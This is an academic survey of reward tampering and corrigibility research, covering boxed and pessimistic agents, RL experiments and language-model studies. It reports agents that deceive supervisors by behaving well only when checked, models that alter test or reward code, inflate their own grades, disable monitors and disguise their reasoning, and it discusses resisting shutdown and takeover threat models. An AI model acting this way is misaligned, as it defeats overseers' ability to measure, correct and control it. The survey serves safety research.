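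Assumption 1 is that a sufficiently advanced agent will form hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a person does. The main objection, which Cohen takes up in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, is that a capable agent may never need to ask where its reward comes from, just as a chess program can win by trying to win. (Some researchers go further and deny that trained policies seek reward at all, a claim that later experiments bear on.) Cohen answers with the example of an agent that gets 50 attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games. It can't know beforehand what scores points, so it has to form and test hypotheses about the source of reward. Once it has learned to do that, it should find that the same strategy works elsewhere. His critics reply that a player can understand exactly how a score comes about and still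 not want points from cheating. This seems fair, because good hypotheses about reward lead to tampering only if the agent wants the reward, and Assumption 1 is not about what the agent wants.

Under Assumption 2, the agent understands what it would gain and lose by learning, and acts rationally on that understanding. But a designer can build an agent that never plans an experiment. It could stop learning after training, or plan with its single most probable model of the world, which usually leaves it little to find out. Developers would have to accept that such an agent performs worse in new situations.

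The agent must also start without a strong bias towards the hypothesis its designers had in mind (Assumption 3). People have such biases. For example, someone who reads a thermometer through a window doesn't suspect that the window sets the temperature. Designers might give the agent a similar bias through its prior or its training data. They would then need a prior that separates the box from the camera in every situation the agent meets, so they would have to know where the task ends and the reward process begins.

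Assumption 4 is that the agent loses little reward by running the test, whichever hypothesis is true. Operators can try to increase that loss. In the example, ending all reward raised the threshold from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. This works only if operators notice the attempt and the agent expects them to. An agent could look for a smaller test, perhaps smudging the lens so that a 0.50 becomes a 0.56.

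Assumption 5 is that if nobody could conceivably find a theoretical argument ruling out some achievement, an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably accomplish it. But the lack of an impossibility proof is weak evidence that something is possible, and designers partly control which actions an agent has. A chess program that can only submit legal moves may have no sequence of moves that lets it tamper with its reward counter, while a program that writes to people has far more options.

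Finally, Assumption 6 is that a sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a less capable opponent at any game it is possible to win. But the agent might not be able to win against humanity, since people move first, own the hardware and may have other AI systems on their side. The argument that the agent would cause human extinction also depends on how far ahead it plans, because an agent that cares about only 100 steps has little reason to build defences against threats such as asteroids.

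In his essay, Cohen estimated how often each assumption will fail among extremely advanced agents whose developers make no effort to avoid it. He says he biased the figures towards optimism. The table gives the probability that an assumption fails for at least the stated share of such agents:

| Assumption | Share of agents | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Human-level hypotheses | 5% | 10% |
| 2. Rational about learning | 40% | 40% |
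| 3. No strong bias towards the intended hypothesis | 35% | 25% |
| 4. Testing is cheap | 30% | 30% |
| 5. Intervention is possible | 10% | 15% |
| 6. The agent beats weaker opponents | 1% | 5% |

He gave only a 10 per cent chance that every one of these agents violates at least one assumption. After accounting for the chances that laws, surveillance or general caution prevent such agents, he estimated the risk of existential catastrophe at 39 per cent or more. These are one researcher's judgements, and most have no data behind them. By "sufficiently advanced" he means an agent that could take over the world if it tried. He does not expect human-level AI to pose this danger, except by helping to build something more capable.

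In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study misspecified objectives rather than an agent's uncertainty about its reward. They observe that most known cases of reward hacking have been harmless and that designers could usually fix the objective. But they argue that when capabilities are advanced enough, pursuing any fixed objective about outcomes tends to end in catastrophe, and they give formal conditions under which it does.

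### An agent in a sealed room

Two years before the intervention argument appeared, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) described an agent that should eventually have no reason to seek power in the outside world. Their paper, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, calls the agent BoMAI, for "Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence". Its computer is in a sealed room with a human operator and has no connection to the outside. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1.

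Time is divided into episodes of m steps, and the agent maximises only the reward in the current episode. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the computer completes the episode, giving a reward of 0 for each remaining step, before the door opens. The agent can influence the outside world through the operator after he leaves, but by then it has received all the rewards for that episode. In a causal diagram of the set-up, no path runs from the agent's action through the outside world to a reward in the same episode.

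The agent has to learn all this. It starts with a large class of possible world-models and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. In most episodes it plans with the single most probable one. In the others a human mentor, who is a different person from the operator, chooses every action. The probability of such an exploratory episode is

p = min(1, η · IG)

where IG is the information the agent expects to gain about the world and about the mentor's way of acting, and η is a constant.

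Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent needs the mentor less over time. In each episode, the agent expects to gain at least p · IG in information, which is at least p²/η because IG is at least p/η. An agent whose prior has finite entropy has only a finite amount to learn, so the expected sum of p² over all episodes must be finite. They also prove that the agent's expected reward per episode eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, to within an arbitrarily small margin. Both results require that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses.

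This arrangement gives the agent less reason to experiment. The mentor does the exploring, and a person has no reason to hold paper in front of a lens. Short episodes also remove the later steps in which the agent could benefit from a successful test.

### The memory cell

The ambiguity between the box and the camera still arises inside the sealed room. Cohen and colleagues imagine an agent that is unsure whether its reward is the number the operator gives or the number the computer has stored. If nobody has ever interfered with the memory, both hypotheses fit the agent's experience perfectly. Under the second, the outside world would matter to the agent again, because it might gain by tricking the operator into starting something there that later changes the memory cell holding *this* episode's reward.

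Their lesson also applies to the causal diagrams of Everitt and Hutter. A diagram may show no dangerous path in the agent's real situation, but the agent acts on its own model, which may contain such a path.

Their remedy is a prior that penalises memory. Every world-model is a program that reads the agent's actions and some random bits, and writes observations and rewards. During an episode the program has a scratch tape of only ℓ cells. Between episodes it can use an unlimited tape. All else being equal, its prior probability is proportional to

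β^ℓ

where β is a number between 0 and 1. A model of the room needs only a limited amount of memory during the episode, since the room can be in only so many states, and it can leave the rest of the world until the episode is over. A model in which this episode's reward depends on what the operator does outside must simulate those events *before* it writes the reward, so it has to fit them on the scratch tape. With β = 0.5, for example, a model that needs 20 more cells starts with about a millionth of the probability.

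The agent does not have to recognise which models are dangerous. Cohen and colleagues call a model *benign* if it predicts rewards from a feature of the real world that does not depend on events outside the room caused by the agent's actions in the same episode. An agent that plans with a benign model expects no extra reward from influencing those events.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem says that as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that the agent plans only with benign models from some episode onwards. Its proof combines three facts:

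1. With probability 1, the agent's most probable model eventually predicts the results of its own behaviour to any desired accuracy.
2. If the memory penalty is harsh enough, this model probably ends up using no more memory than a perfectly accurate one. The proof lumps all the models that use more into a single rival hypothesis. If the prior favours the truth over this rival by a factor of 1,000, the chance that the rival comes out ahead again and again is below 1 in 1,000.
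3. Any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more memory than that.

The third is an assumption, which Cohen and colleagues support with evidence from the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments, where the better agents used more memory in larger environments. They acknowledge that the analogy is loose by calling it a proof of concept. The assumption might fail if a model could slightly simplify its representation of the room and use the memory saved to model the outside world crudely.

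The guarantee is only asymptotic. It holds "from some episode onwards" without specifying which episode, so designers cannot calculate how long to wait. Until then, the agent may plan with a model in which outside events produce reward. The probability that the guarantee holds is also below 1 for any penalty that designers could set in practice. A harsher penalty makes a bad outcome less likely in the limit, but it also favours models too small to be accurate, so the agent presumably needs more experience before it finds an accurate one.

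Cohen and colleagues argue informally that, in the early period, the agent will soon notice that it gets no more reward once the door opens, and that the mentor can teach it this through repetition. The agent never sees the outside world directly, so it should learn this long before it knows enough to make elaborate plans about that world. In a forum post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen writes that he suspects the agent is unambitious for its whole lifetime, and that he used "asymptotically" in the title because that is what he has shown formally.

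### Tampering inside the room

Even when the theorem holds, the agent gains by influencing the operator during the episode, because he is part of the reward process and sits in front of the screen. If he asks for the solution to a problem, the agent has an incentive to give him a convincing one, which may be wrong in ways he can't detect.

Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable, because operators who discover a deception can adjust their procedure and try again. After a faulty proposal, for example, they might use the next episode to ask for the best argument against a new proposal, and so become better judges. The agent could also threaten to cause harm outside unless it receives a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that it could act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing when he leaves. Doing nothing works against an open threat, but this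 defence gives less protection against advice that the operator believes and carries out. The agent has no incentive, however, to make such advice harmful to the world.

The setup also requires that no information leave the room while the door is closed, that the computer's memory remain intact, and that the task fit into one episode. BoMAI is impossible to run because it has to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. Cohen and colleagues hope that designers can use its features in practical systems.

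### Planning for the worst hypothesis

An agent can also plan for the least favourable of several hypotheses, as in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent ranks its world-models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover a set share of the total, such as 99 per cent. It then chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward under any of these models is highest. Because this makes the agent reluctant to explore, it can hand a decision to a human mentor.

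In one example, an agent's operator works in Oxford. Under one of the agent's models, reward equals whatever number someone enters at a certain keyboard there. Under a more benign model, which also has a meaningful probability, seizing the keyboard would bring little reward because the operator would not be satisfied. An ordinary Bayesian agent would gain from testing which model is correct. A sufficiently pessimistic agent considers both models but judges the experiment by the benign one, under which it looks like a bad idea.

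In the example with 100 steps, the task yields 50 under either hypothesis, while a tampering attempt yields 49.5 if tampering does not work. The ordinary agent therefore attempts tampering once it is about 1 per cent sure that it works, whereas a pessimistic agent with a 99 per cent threshold keeps to its task until it is more than 99 per cent sure.

Cohen and Hutter prove, given an assumption about the class of models, that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, not cause any kind of event that has never happened before. The designers don't have to list those events. In the limit, the agent also performs at least as well as its mentor, whom it consults less and less.

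The agent stays cautious only until it rules out the hypothesis that its reward depends on the box. If a leaf blows across the lens and the camera reads it as a 1, the agent sees, without trying anything, that its reward depends on the camera. This rules out the hypothesis about the box, and with it the worst case that made tampering unattractive. Such a false reading is also no longer unprecedented, so designers who rely on pessimism must keep the reward channel free of accidents as well as attacks.

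### When the true world is not among the hypotheses

The guarantees for the boxed and pessimistic agents both require the agent's hypotheses to include the truth, or something close to it. A computer that is part of the world can hardly meet this condition, because a complete model of the world would have to contain the computer and the model it is running.

Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* illustrates the problem with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, sending it actions and receiving observations and rewards, and he can hold the whole game in his head. AIXI is a good theoretical model of agents like him. Emmy is part of the world she acts on, which is larger than she is, has no clear point where her inputs begin, and can alter the parts she is made of. If she starts a search process to help her solve a problem, it may pursue goals other than hers. Such a process could tamper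 with its internal score even if Emmy has nothing to gain from that, much as the *Doom* controller exploited the simulation that trained it.

Another illustrative calculation shows what happens to Bayesian learning when every hypothesis is false. Each day, an agent has a 50 per cent chance of receiving a reward. It considers only two hypotheses, that the chance is 60 per cent or that it is 40 per cent, and starts by treating them as equally likely. Each rewarded day multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each unrewarded day divides them by 1.5. Once rewarded days outnumber unrewarded days by 12, the odds are about 130 to 1, and the agent is more than 99 per cent certain of a false hypothesis. Eventually unrewarded days will lead by 12, and the agent will be just as certain of the other false hypothesis. At either point, a pessimistic agent with a 99 per cent threshold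 would plan with only one of the two hypotheses, so considering the worst case would no longer protect it.

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami examined agents between these two extremes in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (2019). They started from AIXI, let the environment influence parts of the agent, and asked which opportunities for tampering this created. They demonstrated the results in toy environments with AIXIjs, a simulator for agents of this type. They call an agent vulnerable if it chooses to behave differently from an agent with no access to its own internal parts.

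This definition compares behaviour, so it needs no list of forbidden acts. It may be too broad, since an agent that cleans its own lens also behaves differently from one that cannot reach it. The experiments show that an agent will use a way to tamper that its model can represent. Because the researchers decide which parts of the agent to expose, the results don't reveal how an agent would discover a way to tamper that its model leaves out.

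Wyeth and Hutter's 2025 work suggests that the remaining boundary is hard to remove. Their joint AIXI, which predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, can fail to learn even a very simple environment. The boxed agent's theorem depends on predictions becoming accurate along the path the agent takes, so a version for embedded agents would first need a learner whose predictions do this.

### Without fixed channels and fixed steps

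All the agents in this line of work receive their reward through a given channel at numbered steps. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space Time Embedded Intelligence*, write out the standard version, in which the reward at step t is a function of the observation at that step:

rₜ = r(oₜ)

The formula assumes that there is one observation oₜ, that it arrives at a definite place, and that step t + 1 follows step t whatever the agent does.

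In a physical system, several things could count as the reward, because the number passes from the box to the lens, through a cable, into a memory cell and perhaps into a training log. An agent that has ruled out the box by holding up a piece of paper still has to choose between the lens, the cable and the cell, since its past data fit all of them. Each further test involves a part deeper inside the machine. If someone copies the agent's memory to a second computer or replaces the cell, the agent's objective does not determine which number it should maximise. Better knowledge of the environment would not settle this, because the designers never specified which number counts.

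The causal influence diagrams and formulas also fix the number of steps in advance, so they cannot represent an action that adds or removes steps. Suppose an agent takes one step a second and receives a reward of 0.5 at each, or 1,800 an hour. If it can double the speed of its own clock, and the reward process responds at the new rate, it receives 3,600 in the same hour. If the designer instead rewards the average per step, an agent that receives 1 on each step in the morning and 0 in the afternoon can double its average by switching itself off at noon. Neither action changes the reward function or its input, so current-reward-function optimisation and belief-based rewards would not remove the incentive.

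The boxed agent's safety also depends on the computer completing the remaining steps and recording their rewards before the door opens. This order is an assumption in the mathematics, but in a real room a lock and a program have to enforce it. If the computer stalled while the door opened, outside events could again affect a reward the agent optimizes.

Orseau and Ring proposed a definition of intelligence without these boundaries. In their model the environment computes the agent, can modify it, and limits its memory and time. An agent that thinks for too long may miss its opportunity, and a plan that damages the agent's own computation automatically counts against it. The definition describes the best program of a given size that designers could place in the world, as measured by a utility function they supply. It does not explain how the program would learn that function from rewards,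 so it leaves open the question of the box and the camera.

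## 2021 to 2026: do trained agents behave as the theory says?

A perfect maximiser's behaviour depends only on its environment and objective, but a trained agent's behaviour also depends on its training algorithm and how long it was trained. Experiments since 2021 have produced some agents that ignore incentives the formal analysis predicts, and others that fail at a task even though their reward function favours doing it.

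### Actions that someone else can override

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied agents whose chosen action is not always the one that takes place. A supervisor may override a dangerous action, or a damaged motor may turn one movement into another. They add one component to the Markov decision process:

P_A(a | π, s)

This is the probability that action a takes place in state s when the agent has policy π. In an ordinary Markov decision process it equals π(a | s). Because this probability can depend on the whole policy, it can describe a supervisor who tests the policy in a simulation before letting the agent act.

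An agent that loses reward through such interference can respond in two ways. It can bring about a state where nobody interferes, for instance by disabling an off switch. Or it can adopt a policy that gives the supervisor no reason to step in, such as one that looks harmless under inspection. Which of these an agent has an incentive to do depends on the algorithm:

- *Evolution strategies* try out variations of a whole policy and keep those that earn the most. They respond to anything that affects total reward, so both incentives are present.
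- *Q-learning* estimates the value of each action on the assumption that the agent will get its best action at every later step. Overrides don't enter this calculation, so neither incentive is present.
- *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action that really takes place at the next step. The agent allows for later overrides but ignores any override of its present action. It may disable the off switch, but has no incentive to disguise its policy.
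- *Virtual Sarsa* draws the next action from the agent's own policy, whether or not that action takes place. It ignores overrides, as Q-learning does.

Leike and colleagues found in 2017 that Sarsa adapts to such changes and Q-learning does not. They suspected this was because Sarsa learns about the policy it is currently following. Virtual Sarsa also does this but behaves like Q-learning, which refutes that explanation. According to Langlois and Everitt, the behavior depends on which equation the algorithm ends up satisfying.

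Q-learning and virtual Sarsa provably converge to the policy that would be optimal if nobody overrode the agent's actions. Neither algorithm needs to know the transition function, but every action must be carried out in every state infinitely often. Overrides can prevent this, because the agent never sees the result of an action that a supervisor always blocks. The proofs cover only agents that store a separate value for each state and action, so they don't extend to neural networks.

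To test the theory, Langlois and Everitt built a small environment in which the agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality. In the simulation, completing the task earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns 1. In reality, the same actions earn 2 and 3. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, with a penalty of 3. One time in ten, the environment sends the agent to the option it did not choose.

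Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. The average rewards in the table follow from the rules by simple arithmetic:

| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | 0.6 |
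| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

An honest agent that chose reality and always completed the task would average 1.8. Evolution strategies beat this by learning a policy that behaves well only when the supervisor is checking. Q-learning earns the least. Langlois and Everitt still consider it and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable, because agents that keep getting caught reveal the flaw in the reward function.

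Ignoring interference also has a drawback. In one of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables an off switch. In another, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions become random. Agents trained with Q-learning or virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while those trained with empirical Sarsa or evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. A designer can get the desired behaviour in both worlds by choosing what the algorithm records. If it records the action the agent *intended*, Q-learning treats the random actions as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky.

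*Discovering Agents* (2022) redrew the causal diagram of this situation to make explicit that the agent observes the state but not the override when it decides.

Q-learning is indifferent to overrides but still vulnerable to false rewards, because it learns from the observed reward. In the 2017 experiments with a corrupt tile, it spent nearly all its time there.

### Does training make reward the goal?

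In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued against assuming that reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward. In ordinary policy-gradient training, for example, the update has the same form as in decoupled approval, but the reward r replaces the supervisor's score and the action taken replaces the query:

θ ← θ + α · r · ∇ log π(a | s)

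The reward determines how strongly training reinforces whatever computation led to the action. The policy need not receive the reward as an input or represent it. If a cleaning robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training may produce a robot disposed to put rubbish in bins. Training reinforces tampering only if the robot tampers during training and receives reward for it.

An illustrative calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a policy has two actions, a task that pays 1 and an act of tampering that pays 10, and tampers with probability p. The logarithm of the odds of tampering then rises per step by an average of

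α · 9 · p · (1 − p)

This is 2.25α at p = 0.5 but only 0.000009α at p = 0.000001, although tampering yields ten times as much reward in both cases. With a step size α of 0.01, p would take about 11 million steps to rise from 0.000001 to 0.5.

By the same arithmetic, however, the policy does move towards tampering if training continues, even if slowly. Turner's argument therefore applies to the policy at the point where training stops, while most of the theorems concern the limit of training. In the terms Uesato and colleagues use, the convergence incentive to tamper can be strong while the update incentive is tiny. A policy that never tampers during training is an exception, because no reward can then reinforce tampering.

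Other replies point out that some systems can discover tampering without stumbling on it. A planning agent with a learned model of its reward can predict that an action would raise the reward before ever trying it. A language model may have read about reward functions, test programs and ways to cheat them. Cohen's example of an agent that learns to play unfamiliar video games is meant to show that training can favour policies that try to infer where reward comes from. None of this proves that a trained policy will value reward, but it does mean that a lack of exploration offers less protection against tampering.

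Langlois and Everitt give some support to both sides. Many learning algorithms systematically depart from reward maximisation when someone can change the agent's actions, which contradicts the view that reinforcement learning always produces reward maximisers. But evolution strategies did find the reward-maximising policy, including the deception it required. Q-learning still maximises reward, but in an imagined environment where nobody changes the agent's actions.

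### A reward with a ceiling

If tampering could bring only a small, fixed amount of reward, one might expect an agent to collect it and get on with the task. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this on agents with three artificial "needs", for seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need has a level h between 0 and 1, starts at 0.5 and grows slowly. The total drive is

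D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

and the agent receives a reward equal to any fall in D, or a penalty equal to any rise. Over an episode of T steps, these rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … = D₀ − D_T

so the agent can never collect more than the initial drive, which is 3 · 0.5² = 0.75. This holds however often it satisfies a need and whatever means it uses.

The agents had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a gridworld called DoorKey. Reaching the goal at step t added 1 − 0.9 · t/640 to the reward, or about 0.98 for a 17-step solution. In half of the main runs, one of the seven actions reset all three needs to zero. This action is input tampering because it falsifies the need levels that the reward function uses but leaves the function itself unchanged.

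An agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75, even with the reset. Metoyer compared this limit with computed solutions on 200 layouts of the board. With one or two resets, the best of these solutions earned at least 1.46 after discounting on every layout. An optimal agent that sees the whole board would therefore tamper a little and still solve the task.

The trained agents did not behave as the theory predicts. Each setting had 20 runs of about two million steps with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. "Normalised" means the algorithm rescaled its training signals within each batch. KeyCorridor is a second gridworld with a key and a locked door.

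| Task, growth of needs per step, training signals | Solved without the reset | Solved with it | Share of steps spent on the reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 1/160, normalised | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 6% |
| DoorKey, 1/160, not normalised | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 10% |
| DoorKey, 1/40, normalised | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 27% |
| DoorKey, 1/40, not normalised | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 19% |
| KeyCorridor, 1/160, normalised | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | not reported |

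The trained agents kept tampering throughout long episodes, but mainly they failed to learn anything else, and their policies stayed close to random overall. A random policy would use the reset on 14 per cent of steps, and with slowly growing needs the trained agents used it less than that. It is therefore too simple to say that they learned to tamper instead of doing the task. On DoorKey, they collected 93 to 96 per cent of the ceiling and a total reward of about 0.7, less than half of what the computed solutions earned.

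Metoyer suggests an explanation but has not tested it. An agent that acts almost at random will often press the reset, which already brings most of the available relief. The rare reward for reaching the goal then has to compete with frequent small rewards for well-timed resets. Nearly all the agents reached the goal by chance early in training, but few learned to reach it reliably.

In the first setting in the table, a penalty of 0.01 per reset raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 3 out of 20, and penalties of 0.1 and 1 raised it to 20. In a simplified grid, the optimal agent stops using the reset once the penalty exceeds about 0.011. Metoyer had predicted that the trained agents would still tamper at a penalty of 0.1. This was one of 9 registered hypotheses, out of 23, that failed.

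The same experiments produced reward gaming. Some DoorKey agents without a reset action repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again, because each pick-up relieved a need. With normalised signals, none of 20 agents did this when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 18 of 20 did at 1/30. No agent did this persistently in KeyCorridor. Gaming did not benefit the agents either, because the other two needs kept growing. At a growth rate of 1/20, the gaming agents' average return was −0.94.

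The ceiling made it pointless for an optimal agent to abandon the task, but analysing the incentives alone did not predict what PPO would learn. The results also fit poorly with the view that trained agents maximise reward, since these agents passed up more than half of what was available. It is unclear how general the failure is. Metoyer used one algorithm with nearly fixed settings, did not test whether a different amount of built-in randomness would help, and computed the optimal returns after the experiments had finished. The agents also saw only part of the board, while the computed solutions used all of it.

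In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), Metoyer asked whether an automated search could find a more robust reward function. The search varied twelve numbers that define four needs and selected the reward function with which new agents best learned two tasks. That function also helped on a third task not used in the search. But when Metoyer trained new agents with a free reset action, the number of successful DoorKey runs fell from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20. Average success over the course of training fell from 0.83 to 0.14, below the 0.29 that a separate group of agents achieved without artificial needs. The search could not select against this weakness because it had not included the reset action.

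### Language models that can reach their own scoring

The gridworld agents discover tampering by pressing buttons. A language model may instead have information about its reward process before reinforcement learning starts, from its pretraining text or its instructions.

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, starting with flattery of a user's political views and later including some falsification of records. They then gave the models access to the code that computed their reward. In a small share of attempts, the models altered it. According to Metoyer's summary, training on gameable environments can generalise to tampering. This answers part of Turner's argument, because the models had not previously been rewarded for altering their reward code. But the researchers had put the code in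 plain view, so the experiment did not test whether a model would search for it.

Anthropic's study of its own production training, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), used real coding tasks. The researchers first gave the model information about ways to cheat, through specially written documents or its instructions, and the model then learned to cheat. One trick ended the test program early with the signal for success. Another altered the testing software to report passes, which is tampering in the sense used here because it changes the program that produces the reward. The cheating models also attempted sabotage and feigned good behaviour in situations unrelated to the coding tasks. When the training instructions presented the cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.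 What a model learns from a reward therefore depends partly on how its instructions describe the rewarded act, a factor that the formal models of reward leave out.

When a model grades its own answers, its output is part of its reward process, so it does not have to search for that process. Africa and Ting (2025), whose work Metoyer summarises, proved that under certain conditions controlling the reward channel is strictly better for an agent than working on the task. They also observed grade inflation in language models whose self-assigned grades set their reward. Raising a grade without improving the answer directly falsifies the measurement, so it is closer to tampering than to gaming. Training can produce this inflation even if the model has no concept of a reward, because outputs with higher grades receive more reinforcement.

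Also according to Metoyer, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) found that language models exploited flawed rewards in text versions of the AI safety gridworlds. Reinforcement learning locked the models into strategies that earned high reward locally before they discovered safer ones. Adding randomness did not solve the problem, since small amounts had no effect and large amounts made training unstable.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

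Farquhar and colleagues (2025) proposed a training method called MONA ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"). It builds on the idea behind Uesato and colleagues' approval agents, but is specifically meant to prevent plans in which an early step sets up a later exploit that a supervisor might not recognise.

One of their test worlds involves input tampering. The agent is meant to push a single box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box there. Each box pushed into the hole earns reward. The agent can block the camera's view of the hole with a box and then push in more boxes. Blocking the camera earns no immediate reward, but ordinary reinforcement learning credits it with the reward that follows, so the agent learns to do it.

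MONA credits each action only with its immediate reward and a supervisor's judgement of how useful it is likely to be. If the supervisor sees no use in moving a box in front of the camera, training does not reinforce that step, even when it leads to more reward later. In the experiment, the MONA agent learned to deliver one box without blocking the camera.

As in Uesato and colleagues' method, the supervisor need not recognise tampering but must be able to tell which steps help with the task. Otherwise the agent will miss good plans that the supervisor doesn't understand. If a single action both falsifies the reward and collects it, an agent that looks only one step ahead still gains from tampering, so the designers would also need something like decoupled approval.

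### An objective that permits correction

In *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, Fourie (2025) argues on philosophical grounds that instrumental goals are structural features of advanced AI systems, and that people should manage them rather than treat them as faults to eliminate. In recent formal work, researchers nevertheless try to eliminate one of these goals, resisting correction.

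Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts from any objective that does not itself value being preserved, and builds a version of it that accepts updates. The construction has four steps:

1. The agent gains the ability to refuse an update at no cost, as part of each action.
2. For every action, it estimates the future reward it would earn under the original objective *if it refused all updates*.
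3. It receives this estimate as its reward, plus a small bonus δ if it accepts updates.
4. It receives the reward when it chooses the action, before the action takes effect, and it ignores all later rewards.

A gridworld example, with invented numbers, shows how this works. Reaching a target is worth 10 and each step costs 1. The direct route takes four steps, but after two of them the agent crosses a tile that requests a shutdown half the time. A detour of three steps passes a button that disables the request. With δ = 0.1, the values are:

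| Action | Original objective | Transformed objective |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse shutdown | 6 | 6 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | 2 | 6.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 3 | 3 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 3 | 3.1 |

The original objective favours refusal. If designers only prohibited refusal, the agent would press the button. Under the transformed objective, the agent takes the direct route and accepts a shutdown if one comes. Unlike a TI-unaware agent, it doesn't need a false belief about its own future, because it receives reward as though it had refused.

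Hudson proves that the transformed agent performs as well as the original until someone requests an update. He also proves that the agent gains nothing by changing its reward function, even if training has left it pursuing the reward signal itself. The agent receives its reward for that action before the change takes effect.

These results rest on several assumptions:

- The designer must specify which channels carry legitimate updates. Anyone who gains control of such a channel can also change the agent's objective.
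- Interfering with the channel must cost the agent at least something. If pressing the button happened to lie on the quickest route, the transformed agent would have no reason to avoid it.
- The world must react only to what the agent does, not to what its objective is. Everitt and Hutter's requirement that the reward function be private rules out the same connection. Hudson expects that people would cooperate more readily with an agent that accepts correction, in which case a violation would work in its favour.
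- The agent must know the value of each action if it refuses updates. In practice a neural network has to estimate this, so during training the agent must sometimes refuse updates in order to learn what follows.

The transformation also preserves the original objective's ranking of ordinary actions. If that objective rewards higher camera readings, and taping a picture over the lens raises them, the transformed agent will still tape over the lens, though it will accept a correction afterwards.

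Hudson's experiment with language models illustrates this limit. Three models received coding tasks whose tests they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. The instructions told them that a second model would monitor their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. In two of the three conditions, the models also learned that they could disable the monitor. The table gives averages over the three models:

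| Instructions | Exploited the tests | Disabled the monitor | Tried to disguise their reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests | 91.7% | not offered | 16.2% |
| Pass the tests, monitor can be disabled | 87.0% | 73.4% | 17.3% |
| Transformed objective | 92.2% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Exploiting the tests is gaming, while disabling the monitor is closer to tampering because it removes part of the process that judges the output. The transformed objective almost eliminated interference with the monitor but left gaming as common as before, as Hudson intended. The instructions told the models how they were being judged, and the models were not trained with the new objective as their reward, so the experiment shows only how they respond to a description of it.

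### Safety terms that outweigh the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, begins with the negative result that no single reward signal can make an agent fully corrigible in all environments that contain an off switch, disasters that the reward function fails to penalise, and an action that replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as high as any ordinary reward. If ordinary rewards are at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, an agent that never takes this action can earn no more than 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An agent that takes it on the first step, and earns nothing on that step, gets more than 0.9 · 2/(1 − 0.9) = 18.

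His proposal divides the objective into five weighted parts, in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding lasting side effects, and doing the task. The weights differ so much that, for instance, nothing an agent could gain from lying, side effects or the task would make up for acting without approval. In a game with a single decision, every optimal agent therefore waits for approval and tells the truth. The human benefits on average, provided they switch the agent off whenever its action would be worse than a shutdown.

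For several decisions in a row, the guarantee requires these safety margins to exceed

2 · B_max · γ / (1 − γ)

where B_max is the largest possible reward per step and γ is the discount factor. This condition turns out to be very restrictive. The margin for side effects is smaller than α₄, while B_max is larger than 4 · α₄, because the three higher-priority weights all exceed α₄. The condition can therefore hold only if

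γ / (1 − γ) < 1/8

which means γ < 1/9. Such an agent gives a reward two steps away less than 1/81 of its full weight, so the theorem covers only extremely short-sighted agents. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights for agents that look further ahead, but raising the higher weights also raises B_max. This calculation follows from his stated conditions and does not appear in the paper.

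The agent also adds its five parts into one number. The multi-step theorem assumes that this number stays within fixed bounds, and an action that rewired all five parts to give a huge constant would break that assumption. The proof shows how to stop an agent from trading safety for task reward, but not how to stop it from altering the measurements of safety. Those measurements would be learned models, for example of whether a statement is true. Nayebi says his approach moves the risk of reward hacking into the quality of these measurements. His bound on failures allows for small errors, as long as they stay small after every possible history, including histories that never occurred in training.

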